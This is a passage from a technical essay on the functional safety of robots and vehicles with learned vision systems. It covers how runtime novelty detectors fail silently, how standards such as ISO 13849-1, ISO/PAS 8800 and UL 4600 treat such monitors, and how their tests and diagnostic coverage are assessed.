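The main objection to these architectures is that conventional sensors cannot recognise many of the hazards in handling objects. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a pan, but it cannot tell whether the pan is hot or distinguish a knife from a ruler. In a kitchen, a learned vision system may be the only part of the robot that can recognise a blade pointing at someone. A design that gives this system no rated role may leave the most serious hazard without rated protection.

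A safety function does not have to recognise an object if it keeps people away from everything the robot handles. Suppose the arm reaches 0.9 metres, holds objects up to 0.3 metres long and stops within 0.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres. These distances add up to 1.68 metres, so if the scanner stops the arm whenever someone is within 1.7 metres, the arm will be still before the person can reach the object. While driving, the robot can carry objects in a closed box, which protects people from pans, blades and broken bottles alike.

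Some of these hazards can also be measured directly. A temperature probe in the gripper can detect a hot pan, and engineers can specify and test the probe like any other sensor. There is no comparable probe for sharpness. A stopped arm holding a bare knife can still cut somebody who walks into it, so the knife needs a sheath before the robot picks it up.

This approach works for a robot that fetches factory parts, though it takes some extra time and floor space. It does not work for a robot that hands a knife to a cook, because the robot cannot reach the cook while keeping a safe distance. Limiting the arm's force helps little, since a sharp blade cuts with very little force. The manufacturer could change the task so that the robot puts the knife on a table and withdraws before the cook picks it up. If the robot must hand over the knife directly, people's safety depends on the learned system,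 which then needs the specification and test evidence of a safety function.

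## Who monitors the monitor

If people depend on a learned detector, as they would with the robot that hands over a knife, there must be a way to tell when the detector stops working. This is difficult because a failed detector usually raises no alarm, just like a working one that has found nothing unusual, so the robot drives on in both cases.

False alarms help a little in checking that a detector still works. If it needlessly stops the example robot at random an average of ten times in a 16-hour day, the chance of a whole day without a false alarm is about one in 22,000, so a quiet day would be strong evidence of a fault. But this evidence disappears as the detector improves and false alarms become rare. A detector that no longer recognises oil can also keep stopping the robot for new posters.

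### How a detector falls silent

Suppose again that only the monitor protects people in out-of-domain conditions, which endanger someone once in 100 hours. The monitor can fail to respond for several quite different reasons:

- **Dead hardware.** A broken wire leaves the alarm line permanently at "no alarm".
- **Frozen images.** The camera software crashes, and the detector scores the same picture of an empty aisle ten times a second.
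- **Wrong files.** A technician installs the threshold or the model meant for a different camera.
- **Late answers.** The processor is overloaded, and the alarm for a patch of oil comes after the wheels have reached it.
- **Blindness.** The factory coats its floor with glossy paint, and engineers raise the threshold so that the shine no longer stops the robot. Oil looks much like the new paint, so it now scores below the threshold too.

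In every case except blindness, something differs from what the engineers intended, and they can check for that difference. A blind detector runs the right model with the intended threshold and produces its output on time, so these checks do not reveal the blindness.

### The Category 2 test rules

In Category 2 of ISO 13849-1, the structure with one regularly tested channel, the test equipment has its own way of stopping the machine. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the German accident insurers' guide to the 2023 edition, gives these conditions:

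- The test rate must be at least 100 times the average demand rate, or in exceptional cases at least 25 times. Alternatively, the test may take place at the moment of each demand, if the equipment can detect the failure and make the machine safe before the danger arises.
- The test channel's mean time to dangerous failure must be at least half that of the channel it tests.
- Diagnostic coverage must be at least 60% for each part of the channel: sensor, logic and output.
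- The part that evaluates the test results must be outside the tested channel.
- If the function needs PL d, a failed test must bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there until someone has repaired the fault. Up to PL c, a warning can be enough if a safe state is impracticable.
- The test must not create a danger itself, for example by lengthening the response time.

The conditions on test rate and reliability used to apply only when designers used the standard's simplified calculation. Since the 2023 edition, they apply to every Category 2 design.

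With one demand per 100 hours, the monitor needs at least one test an hour, or one every four hours in the exceptional case. A failure between tests is dangerous only if a demand comes before the next test. The formula used earlier for the scanner's stop function gives a chance of this of 0.5% for hourly tests, 2% for tests every four hours and 7.6% for one test per 16-hour day. Testing less often within the permitted range raises the failure frequency only slightly. In an example from *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020), testing 25 times per demand instead of 100 raises the PFH from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. ISO published a more flexible calculation method, ISO/TR 13849-3, in March 2026, but a designer who uses it still has to meet these minimum rates to claim Category 2.

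The example robot can easily exceed the minimum test rate. It makes 200 trips in a 16-hour day, so a test at every shelf stop gives 12.5 tests an hour, which is enough even if demands came once in eight hours. Testing while the robot is stopped also avoids lengthening the response time. If a test image replaced a camera image while the robot was driving at full speed, the robot would travel an extra 12 centimetres before the next real score.

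Under the reliability rule, if the channel's parts fail dangerously once in 40 years on average, the test channel must average at least 20 years between dangerous failures. The evaluation rule affects the design more, because the detector's computer must not evaluate its own test. Hauke and colleagues consider it unacceptable for test equipment to exist only as software in the tested channel. The example robot could use its safety controller, a separate and much simpler computer, to request each test and cut the power if the expected alarm does not arrive.

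Testing on each demand works only for the output side. When the detector triggers a stop, the safety controller can check that the wheels slow down and apply a second brake if they don't. But if the detector misses the oil, the controller receives no signal that a demand has occurred.

### What diagnostic coverage counts

Diagnostic coverage is a share of dangerous failures, so an average can hide an untested part. Suppose that the camera, computer and stop circuit fail dangerously at rates in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1. A test that inserts a stored image after the camera catches none of the camera's failures, and we can assume that it catches 90% of the others. The average coverage is

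(2 × 0 + 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 60%

This would be enough as an average, but the design does not qualify for Category 2, because the camera's own coverage is zero.

The computer also needs more than one kind of test. For coverage above 60% in programmable logic, ISO 13849-1 requires measures for the changeable memory, the fixed memory and the processing unit, each with at least 60% coverage. Running a stored test image exercises all three but can easily miss a small memory fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 cites findings that random bit errors rarely affect deep neural networks much. An altered parameter might therefore leave the test image's score almost unchanged but still matter for another image. A checksum over the whole model file would reveal the change.

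Like the PFH, diagnostic coverage doesn't count misses by a detector that has no fault, so a monitor could have 99% diagnostic coverage and still miss every film of oil.

### Dormant failures and clause 7.4.12

Test equipment can also fail unnoticed. Engineers call such a failure dormant, because it has no effect until the tested part fails too. Clause 7.4.12 of the third edition of IEC 61508-2 contains the new requirements for diagnostic functions. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the technology consultancy Gofore, the new edition clarifies how to handle dormant failures in diagnostics. Gofore adds that there is hope this will end the arguments about "diagnostics of diagnostics" that are common in independent assessments.

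IEC lists "diagnostic function failure" and "diagnostic undetected failure" among the newly defined terms in part 4 of the new edition. According to IEC's summary, a new annex in part 6 gives examples of how to include failures of the diagnostic function in safety calculations. The committee seems to treat a failed diagnostic as another failure with its own rate, which does not automatically require another diagnostic.

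A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Take the earlier example of a camera that fails dangerously λ = 10⁻⁶ times per hour, with a diagnostic that catches c = 90% of these failures. Suppose that the diagnostic itself fails silently 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the highest rate that Category 2 would allow for this camera. If it is dead for a fraction u of the time on average, the frequency of uncaught camera failures is

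λ × [(1 − c) + c × u]

| Checks on the diagnostic | Average share of time it is dead | Uncaught camera failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| none in 20 years | 16% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| once a year | 0.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a diagnostic that never fails | 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Leaving the diagnostic unchecked for 20 years more than doubles the result, but checking it every year removes nearly all of that increase. A technician could check it by covering the lens and seeing whether the robot reports a fault.

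### Self-tests with stored images

An obvious test for a novelty detector is to feed it a stored picture of something unusual and see whether the robot reacts. How much of the monitor this test covers depends on where the picture enters and what the safety controller compares. The table covers the case where the picture enters just after the camera.

| Failure | Does the stored picture reveal it? | More direct check |
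|---|---|---|
| dead camera | no | check that new images keep arriving |
| dead processor or stop circuit | yes, if the test alarm goes all the way to the relay that cuts the power | none needed |
| frozen images | no | a blinking lamp at the edge of the camera's view |
| wrong model file | yes, if the controller compares the exact score with a recorded one | checksum |
| wrong threshold | yes, if one picture scores just above the correct threshold and another just below | comparison with the approved value |
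| late answers | only if they are late during the test | a timer on every answer |
| blindness to real conditions | no | none for unforeseen conditions |

A test with one stored picture can miss an incorrect threshold. If the threshold should be 0.8 and the picture scores 0.95, the test still passes when the threshold is wrongly set to 0.9. With two pictures that score 0.79 and 0.81, the controller can check that the monitor stays silent for the first and raises an alarm for the second, which reveals any threshold outside that range. Alternating the pictures also reveals an alarm line stuck in either position.

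A passed self-test therefore shows that the chain from the stored picture to the relay works, but not that the detector will catch the next unusual scene. The engineers chose the picture because the detector recognised it as unusual, and an unchanged model gives the same picture the same score every time. After 4,000 hourly tests, the manufacturer has 4,000 results about the hardware but no more evidence than the first test gave that the detector can recognise other unusual scenes.

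A light curtain can have a similar self-test that shows much more. Hauke and colleagues describe a test that briefly switches off the curtain's light sources and checks that the machine's output switches off. The receiver cannot distinguish a dark source from a beam blocked by a hand, so the test imitates every opaque object that could block that beam. A stored picture of one oil film cannot represent other films in this way.

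### Causes that the policy and detector share

A detector can also fail at the very moment when the policy does. Its average miss rate is then misleading, because the frequency of unprotected errors depends on

P(policy error) × P(miss, given a policy error)

If a detector misses 5% of unusual scenes overall but half of those in which the policy errs, it prevents only half of the errors. To support a 5% miss rate for scenes in which the policy errs, the detector would have to catch 59 policy errors without a miss. Unusual scenes that the policy handled well don't count towards the 59.

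The policy and the detector share the camera, and they may also share a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x). Reusing the policy's extractor can save computing time, but the policy's command and the detector's score then both depend on the same f(x). If a dry floor and an oily one give the same f(x), they get the same command and the same score, even if the oil was visible in the image. Separate extractors trained on the same pictures avoid this exact problem, but both may still have learned to ignore shiny patches.

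TR 5469 says engineers should justify a learned monitor by its independence from the main system. It warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. To reduce shared mistakes, it suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and types of AI. Engineers who claim that redundant networks have no common cause failures should base the claim on verification and validation, and demonstrate it in simulation. This is demanding because a simulation can only include the common causes that someone has modelled.

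ISO 13849-1 is of little help here. Its checklist against common cause failures awards up to 100 points for eight measures, and a design needs at least 65. Suppose that somebody applied it to a policy and a detector on separate computers with the same training data. They could score 75 without any points for diversity or well-tried components:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| separate signal paths | 15 |
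| protection against overload | 15 |
| failure analysis during development | 5 |
| training of the developers | 5 |
| protection against electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| protection against heat, damp and similar conditions | 10 |

The checklist is meant for channels within a safety system, and none of its entries concerns training data, so a manufacturer has to analyse training data separately. Annex E in the third edition of IEC 61508-2 could provide a framework, since it introduces requirements on common cause failures. IEC also lists new definitions of "common cause initiators" and "common cause coupling". On an ordinary reading of these terms, a gap in the training data would be an initiator, and using the same data for both networks would be a coupling.

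Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, list design principles from a French industrial research programme, including that a monitor should share no safety-relevant failure mode with the AI it monitors. They monitored a network that assesses pictures of car welds, using fixed rules for brightness and blur instead of a second network. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the rules caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of disturbance, and between 21% and 32% of the alarms were false. Such rules do not depend on the network's features, but they depend on the same camera and respond only to brightness and blur, so a sharp, well-lit picture of oil would not trigger an alarm.

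Sharing a processor creates another problem, because the monitor and the controller compete for computing time. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, point out that giving a detector longer to respond can make it more accurate but leaves less computing time for the network it monitors. They chose the settings of a detector and a camera-based braking network together, using a measure of risk that combines how often failures occur with how severe they are. This reduced risk by 42.3% from the baseline while using the same amount of computing resources.

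That is a good reason to design the policy and the detector together, but it also ties them to each other. Suppose the example robot's processor needs 60 milliseconds per image for the policy and 35 for the detector, which fits into the 100 milliseconds between images. A retrained policy that needs 70 milliseconds brings the total to 105. If the images wait in a queue, the detector's answers are 2.9 seconds late after one minute, during which the robot can travel 3.4 metres. On a shared processor, the manufacturer must therefore recheck the monitor's timing after every change to the policy, even if the detector is unchanged. A separate computer avoids the recheck but costs more.

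### The regress argument

The need to check the checking equipment suggests a general argument against relying on monitors:

1. People may depend on a monitor only if something would reveal that it has stopped working.
2. A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, so only a second monitor can reveal the failure.
3. The second monitor can also stop working without any sign.
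4. It therefore needs a third monitor, which needs a fourth, and so on.
5. Nobody can build an endless series, so people may not depend on any monitor.

Premise 2 is often avoidable. If the detector has to send an "all clear" signal every 100 milliseconds, and the safety controller stops the robot whenever the signal is late, a dead detector can no longer be mistaken for one that has found nothing wrong. The controller needs only a timer for this. The timer can fail too (premise 3), but only in a few ways, which engineers can list, test for and estimate the rates of.

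Premise 1 is also stricter than the standards, which require only that unnoticed failures be rare enough. Hauke and colleagues explain that in Categories 3 and 4, the function is lost only if both channels and the test equipment all fail dangerously. The standard treats this as extremely unlikely to happen unnoticed and therefore requires little of the test equipment. In their view, test equipment should not fail before the part it checks, but making it far more reliable than the safety device is not worthwhile.

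The chain of monitors ends at a part simple enough to verify by conventional methods, which is the idea behind the Simplex architecture. This works well for dead hardware, frozen images, wrong files and late answers, because engineers can define the correct state without relying on the detector's judgement: the image is new, the checksum matches, or the answer is on time.

To check detection ability, however, a part would have to determine independently whether there is oil ahead when the detector reports "all clear". If a simple conventional sensor could do that reliably, the manufacturer should use it for the safety function and would not need to rely on the detector. If only another learned model can do it, that model is as hard to verify as the detector.

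The monitor can still be checked periodically with a staged test, in which the tester knows the right answer in advance. A worker could pour a little water on the floor at the start of each shift and see whether the robot slows down. This tests the lens, lighting, detector and wheels together. If the worker used oil on the painted floor, the test could also reveal the blindness caused by the glossy paint. A wet sample of the old concrete would not reveal it, because the robot might still recognise liquid there.

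Hauke and colleagues accept manual tests only in exceptional cases, because people skip them when they are busy or find the tests inconvenient. They recommend that the controller warn when a test is overdue and, after a grace period, trigger a safe reaction. On its way to the charger, the robot could also drive past a permanent target, such as a glossy plate that imitates oil. Engineers would have to keep pictures of the plate out of the training data, or the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

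The right answer may also become available afterwards. Kaakai and Raffi propose a separate offline function that analyses recorded data, looks for drift and supervises the online monitor. Inspectors could label some of the recordings, and field indicators such as wheel slip could point to misses. This can't prevent accidents that have already happened, but it can show that the detector no longer recognises out-of-domain inputs before the same oil causes another accident.

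Staged tests and recordings can therefore check whether the monitor detects liquid and other named conditions, to the extent that the samples resemble what the robot will meet. No part of the robot, simple or complex, can check this in advance for conditions that nobody has foreseen. Nobody can stage such a condition, and a recording shows it only after the robot has driven through it.

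## What ISO/PAS 8800 expects of runtime monitoring

Machinery standards do not yet contain a full method for developing a learned detector, but the car industry has had one since December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI, mainly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles. It requires developers to keep checking an AI system's safety after release. The public evidence suggests that it offers onboard out-of-domain monitors as one possible measure but does not require them.

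ISO sells the full text and publishes only the introduction and contents list for free. Public evidence about individual clauses therefore comes only from their headings and from accounts by engineers who have worked with the document.

### Malfunctions and output insufficiencies

The specification adapts two older vehicle standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. ISO lists random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies as three sources of risk in AI elements. An output insufficiency appears to mean an output that is not good enough for safety even though the hardware works and the code is correct. For example, the robot's detector might give an oil film a score of 0.7 when the threshold is 0.8.

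Scholz and colleagues trace such outputs to weaknesses in development. Gaps in the training data, for example, can leave the model without a property it needs, such as robustness to small changes in its input, and the model then makes errors in operation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had proposed that the specification, which was still in preparation, should use a causal model of this kind. It also argued that assuring the safety of machine learning would require statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate.

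The published specification does not set a permitted failure rate. According to ISO, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to achieve an acceptably low risk. For each project, developers instead have to write an assurance argument, which explains with evidence why the AI is safe enough for its use.

### From a vehicle hazard to a detector's threshold

The specification's lifecycle starts after the hazard analysis. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) objects that the specification requires a traceable link between the vehicle's acceptable risk and the component's targets but gives no method for making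 it. A monitor's permitted miss rate therefore has to come from outside the specification, as with the robot's limit of one missed patch of liquid in 1,250.

Clause 9 covers the next step, deriving requirements for the AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, restates many of the binding requirements. Each AI safety requirement must trace back to a requirement or critical scenario from the wider system, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the AI meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider system. For the example robot, the developers would have to report that the detector cannot recognise films of water too thin to show in the image.

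Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through these steps for a monitor of the operational domain. Their car offers hands-off driving only on motorways. The hazard is that it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. Their requirements for the part that checks the car's location include the following:

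- It combines satellite positioning, camera and radar.
- It classifies the car's location as inside or outside the domain with at least 99% accuracy in normal day and night driving, and makes no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- It calculates its confidence that the car is inside the domain at least five times a second. If this falls below 0.80, it requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which alerts the driver and slows the car.

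The numbers are illustrative, and the accuracy requirement shows how easily such numbers can conflict. Five results a second amount to 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, but the other half of the requirement allows only one. The two limits are consistent only if a long run of wrong results counts as a single false classification, which the requirement does not specify.

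Abbaspour and colleagues propose testing the finished system against a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raising the confidence threshold, for example to 0.85, if the system falls short. A higher threshold would catch more doubtful cases, but it would do little about the original hazard if the car is wrongly confident that it is on the motorway. The different sensors are the better protection against that mistake, because they may give conflicting locations.

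Clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. Scholz and colleagues show one way to do this for a network that estimates the position of a motor's rotor. They first determined that the motor control could tolerate position errors of up to 3 degrees. They then disturbed the network's inputs by increasing amounts to see when its errors exceeded this limit. The ideal detector would raise an alarm whenever the errors exceeded the limit and at no other time, even if the input was novel.

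However, the threshold was tuned separately for each detector and each type of disturbance. This is not possible in service, where the type of disturbance is not known in advance. Even with this advantage, none of the four detectors fully met the target for random noise or changes in load.

### Required, recommended or an example

| Step | What the specification requires | Status of runtime monitoring |
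|---|---|---|
| deriving AI safety requirements (clause 9) | requirements that support the safety measures used in operation | necessary only if the developer chooses it as a measure |
| restricting output insufficiencies, and setting thresholds (9.5.4 and 9.5.5) | not public | probably guidance |
| choosing the architecture (clause 10) | sufficient measures against AI errors, and an argument that they work | an example |
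| assurance argument (clause 8) | not public in detail | needs evidence if the argument relies on it |
| operation after release (clause 14) | continued monitoring, a response to unacceptable risks, and new approval for modified systems | required as a process, but apparently not as an on-board detector |

The headings provide the clearest evidence for the third row. Clause 10.5 is called "Examples of architectural and development measures for AI systems", and Annex G, which expands on it, is informative, so it contains no requirements. In the August 2024 draft, this annex had sections on out-of-distribution data, measuring a model's uncertainty and monitoring a changing environment. A developer could therefore leave out a novelty detector and still conform if other measures were sufficient. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise describes the specification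 as strictly non-prescriptive about how developers implement its objectives.

The last row depends on what "monitoring" means. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, clause 14 requires continuous monitoring in operation and new approval before a modified AI system returns to service. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of AI behaviour and performance in its lifecycle summary. Neither account shows that the vehicle itself must detect unfamiliar inputs and react at once. A manufacturer could monitor its vehicles by collecting recordings and analysing them every week, which would reveal a growing problem but would not stop a car in time.

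Clause 14.6.2, on technical safety measures during operation, is the most likely place for a stricter rule about on-board monitors. Its text is not public, so a developer should check it before claiming conformity without such a monitor.

The rule on new approval would also affect novelty detectors that need frequent adjustment. For example, raising a detector's threshold after the factory painted its floor would probably count as modifying the AI system. A proper review before approval might reveal that the detector no longer detected oil.

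### The BSI stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the specification to a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The example begins with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the car is likely to pass, its braking distance and the number of images it takes of each sign. The result is three safety requirements:

- The system must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images.
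- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per image.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The example does not give the permissible number of missed signs, so a reader cannot check how the 95% follows from it. Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one measure that engineers can use during training, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors and must be at least 0.90. The engineers must still show that a model which reaches 0.90 meets all three requirements, because good results on one could offset poor results on another.

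The model must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects blocking the view. These six features have 1,728 possible combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. The original data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, which averages about 30 images per combination across all kinds. The team therefore adds artificial fog, glare and rain to existing images. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model keeps its precision of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

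The only runtime monitor in the example is an optional software check that could reject an image before it reaches the model, either because the image is too dark or noisy or because the camera has dead pixels or other damage. A rejection could trigger a safe state in the wider system. Hawkins gives no thresholds or permitted miss rate for this check, and the example has no learned novelty detector. The example also covers only one pass through development and leaves out the operation phase, so it is weak evidence about what the specification expects after release.

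The haze result nevertheless shows where a monitor would be useful. Hawkins suggests that, after such a test, engineers might agree that the system should operate only up to a certain level of fog. To stay within that limit, the car would need an onboard monitor to measure the fog, and that monitor would have a specific condition to detect and a tested limit to enforce.

### A learned monitor as an AI element

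A monitor that protects people from an AI model's errors may itself contain an AI model. Nolte and colleagues quote the specification's definition of an AI model as something that produces an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A network that scores novelty clearly meets this definition, but a rule that rejects images below a brightness chosen by an engineer does not.

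It is less clear whether purely statistical detectors contain an AI model. The small detector described earlier arguably does, because its five parameters for brightness and contrast come from data. This may matter little in practice, because ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some AI technology. That technology corresponds to class I in TR 5469, and this detector probably belongs in that class.

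ISO's introduction includes AI used "as a safety mechanism" if the AI could foreseeably have safety requirements. A learned monitor that people depend on therefore needs the same kind of development as the model it watches, including suitable data, tests and an assurance argument. The redesigned robot's detector only makes the robot slow down earlier, so it has no safety requirement to detect anything.

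The required integrity comes from ISO 26262, which assigns safety requirements an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D according to severity, exposure and how well people could control the situation. According to Hawkins, the requirements of ISO 26262 still apply to random hardware faults and classic systematic faults in an AI system. The monitor's computer and ordinary code would therefore have to meet the ASIL of the safety requirement assigned to the monitor. The published accounts describe no separate integrity scale for the trained model. Developers have to argue that the model's remaining errors are acceptable, and an assessor has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for, say, ASIL D.

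A component with no ASIL can still cause harm. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example of hands-off driving, the location check has no ASIL because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. But a wrong result could lead to a collision, so they argue that the check needs a full analysis of its insufficiencies.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rely less on AI for safety. In its example, a neural network estimates how much charge a car battery holds, and a simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature. The monitor can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network.

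This is the same idea as in the Simplex architecture. If the simple monitor cannot intervene in every type of network failure, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements itself. In the battery example, the monitor handles only some failures, so the team still had to examine how the network responds to disturbed sensor readings.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its runtime monitor as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as support for ISO/PAS 8800's clauses on operational monitoring. The monitor's decisions trace back to formal specifications, and through them to safety goals. This argument does not extend to learned novelty detectors, because no formal specification defines their novelty scores.

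### Use on the factory robot

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles, but the robot's manufacturer could use its method as a source of requirements for class II technology. The manufacturer has to assemble these requirements itself until ISO/IEC TS 22440 is available. ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as adapting parts of TR 5469's general framework to road vehicles, so the two documents should be reasonably compatible.

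The manufacturer would start from the requirement that the liquid detector miss no more than one patch in 1,250. It would then define the input space (three liquids, concrete floors, light from 200 to 1,000 lux), derive requirements for the detector and its data, report which films the detector cannot detect, and plan how to find misses in service.

The manufacturer has to count missed patches as well as missed images, because a detector can meet a requirement for single images and still exceed the limit on missed patches. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each patch before the robot has to react, and the detector must recognise liquid in at least 95% of images, the same figure as for stop signs. If its errors were independent, a detector that just met this requirement would miss the liquid in all ten images only about once in ten trillion patches. But suppose it recognises the liquid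 in 97% of images for 99% of patches, and never recognises it in the remaining 1%, perhaps because those films are too thin. It then averages 96% and meets the requirement for images, but it misses at least one patch in 100, which is 12.5 times the limit.

Following ISO/PAS 8800 does not produce a performance level or safety integrity level. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) is a separate rating for road vehicles, and it depends partly on how well a driver could take control. An assessor who accepts ISO/PAS 8800 as a good development method would still have to decide whether the robot's complete safety function meets ISO 13849 or IEC 61508.

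The method may also be incomplete for the newest robot policies. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined large language models in vehicles and found the specification's measures currently incomplete for them. One difficulty is that the model developer and the vehicle manufacturer each control only part of the safety work. A robot manufacturer that buys a vision-language-action model would face the same problem. If the supplier does not disclose the training data, the manufacturer can hardly show which conditions the data left out or build a detector that compares new images with the training data.

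### The revision

ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise the specification. It had considered splitting the specification into two parts but dropped the proposals for both parts. The entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* has the stage code 00.98 (proposal abandoned), dated 16 March 2026.

ISO is continuing this work as a full International Standard. On 7 October 2026, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Part 2 will set requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add details for particular methods such as machine learning. Requirements specific to novelty detectors would therefore fit better in a later part. A separate technical report on applying the 2024 specification to automotive examples has been in preparation since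 June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

Both new parts are at an early stage and still cover only road vehicles. TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508 are likely to matter more to a robot manufacturer that needs a rating under machinery standards.

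## What UL 4600 expects of runtime monitoring

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must argue that a vehicle's AI is safe enough. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, they must argue that the whole vehicle is safe, including its maintenance and any outside services on which its safety depends. UL 4600 calls this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard has no equivalent of a performance level (PL). Underwriters Laboratories (2020), which published the first edition, confirms that it defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk.

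Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work on UL 4600. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, he explains that the standard covers the safety case, not the product. Manufacturers may use any sensors and software, but they have to follow the standard's rules when they explain why the result is safe.

### Prompts and scope

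Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, and most of the detail is in the "prompt elements" below it, which are topics for the safety case to address. The prompts are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and a further group lists pitfalls to avoid. For example, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a required prompt on how a software update affects the measurements that support the safety case. A highly recommended prompt covers metrics for a company's safety culture. Koopman says that developers need to address only what matters for their product. The lists are incomplete by design, so a developer who has answered every prompt may still have missed a hazard.

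The third and current edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. In *Intent and key principles*, UL mentions mining, agriculture and light drones as well as cars, and expects later standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular products. According to the scope of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), many of the prompts apply to other autonomous systems, but the committee wrote its extensive lists of prompts for light road vehicles.

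The example robot moves through a factory unsupervised, so the standard covers its driving fairly well but offers much less for its arm. The third edition leaves the specific task, such as delivering fragile cargo, to end-product standards, and mechanical hazards, such as pinch points, to existing rules. A manufacturer could fill some of the gap with the University of York's *SACE* (2022, updated July 2026), which gives guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems in general.

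### Leaving the operational domain

According to the scope statement of UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a manufacturer that excludes a hazard from the operational domain must still argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk. In one of its examples, a vehicle's domain excludes snow, but unforecast snow may still fall during a trip. The safety case argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane despite the snow, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough at that location for the risk from occasional stops to be acceptable.

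The vehicle also has to detect that it has left its domain. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older definitions of safety often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Without an operator, the vehicle must enforce its own limits. It might stay parked when conditions are outside the domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when they change suddenly during a trip. The example robot could stay on its charger when the light is below 200 lux, but it would also need a response to oil that leaks onto the floor while it is moving.

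The monitor will miss some exits from the domain, and the safety case has to cover those too, because UL 4600 requires developers to argue that the risk is acceptable despite incorrect or misleading sensor data. For oil, the manufacturer of the redesigned robot could cite the longer scanner field, which lets the robot stop in time even if the monitor misses the oil.

Stopping can be unsafe. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. Some of the vehicles had probably stopped because they could not handle the situation. No case definitely harmed anyone, but a stationary vehicle can delay an ambulance, and a stationary robot can block a fire exit. Restarting can be worse. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the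 pedestrian underneath. An out-of-domain monitor that lets the robot drive on as soon as the score falls could lead to the same kind of accident, which is a good reason to require a worker to reset it.

### Monitors and what they check

UL 4600 requires run-time monitoring to check that the system responds correctly to faults and that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Because the standard does not prescribe technology, a developer can meet this requirement without a novelty detector. A developer whose safety case relies on a detector has to explain why the detector and the policy would not fail together, as they could if both used the same camera.

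*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, evaluates a design for driverless trains against UL 4600 as a thought experiment. Two channels look for obstacles on the track, one with conventional image processing and one with a neural network. If both find an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the train uses the shorter distance. If they disagree for some time about whether there is an obstacle, the train makes an emergency stop. Because the two methods differ so much, the paper treats their failures as independent and multiplies the failure probabilities.

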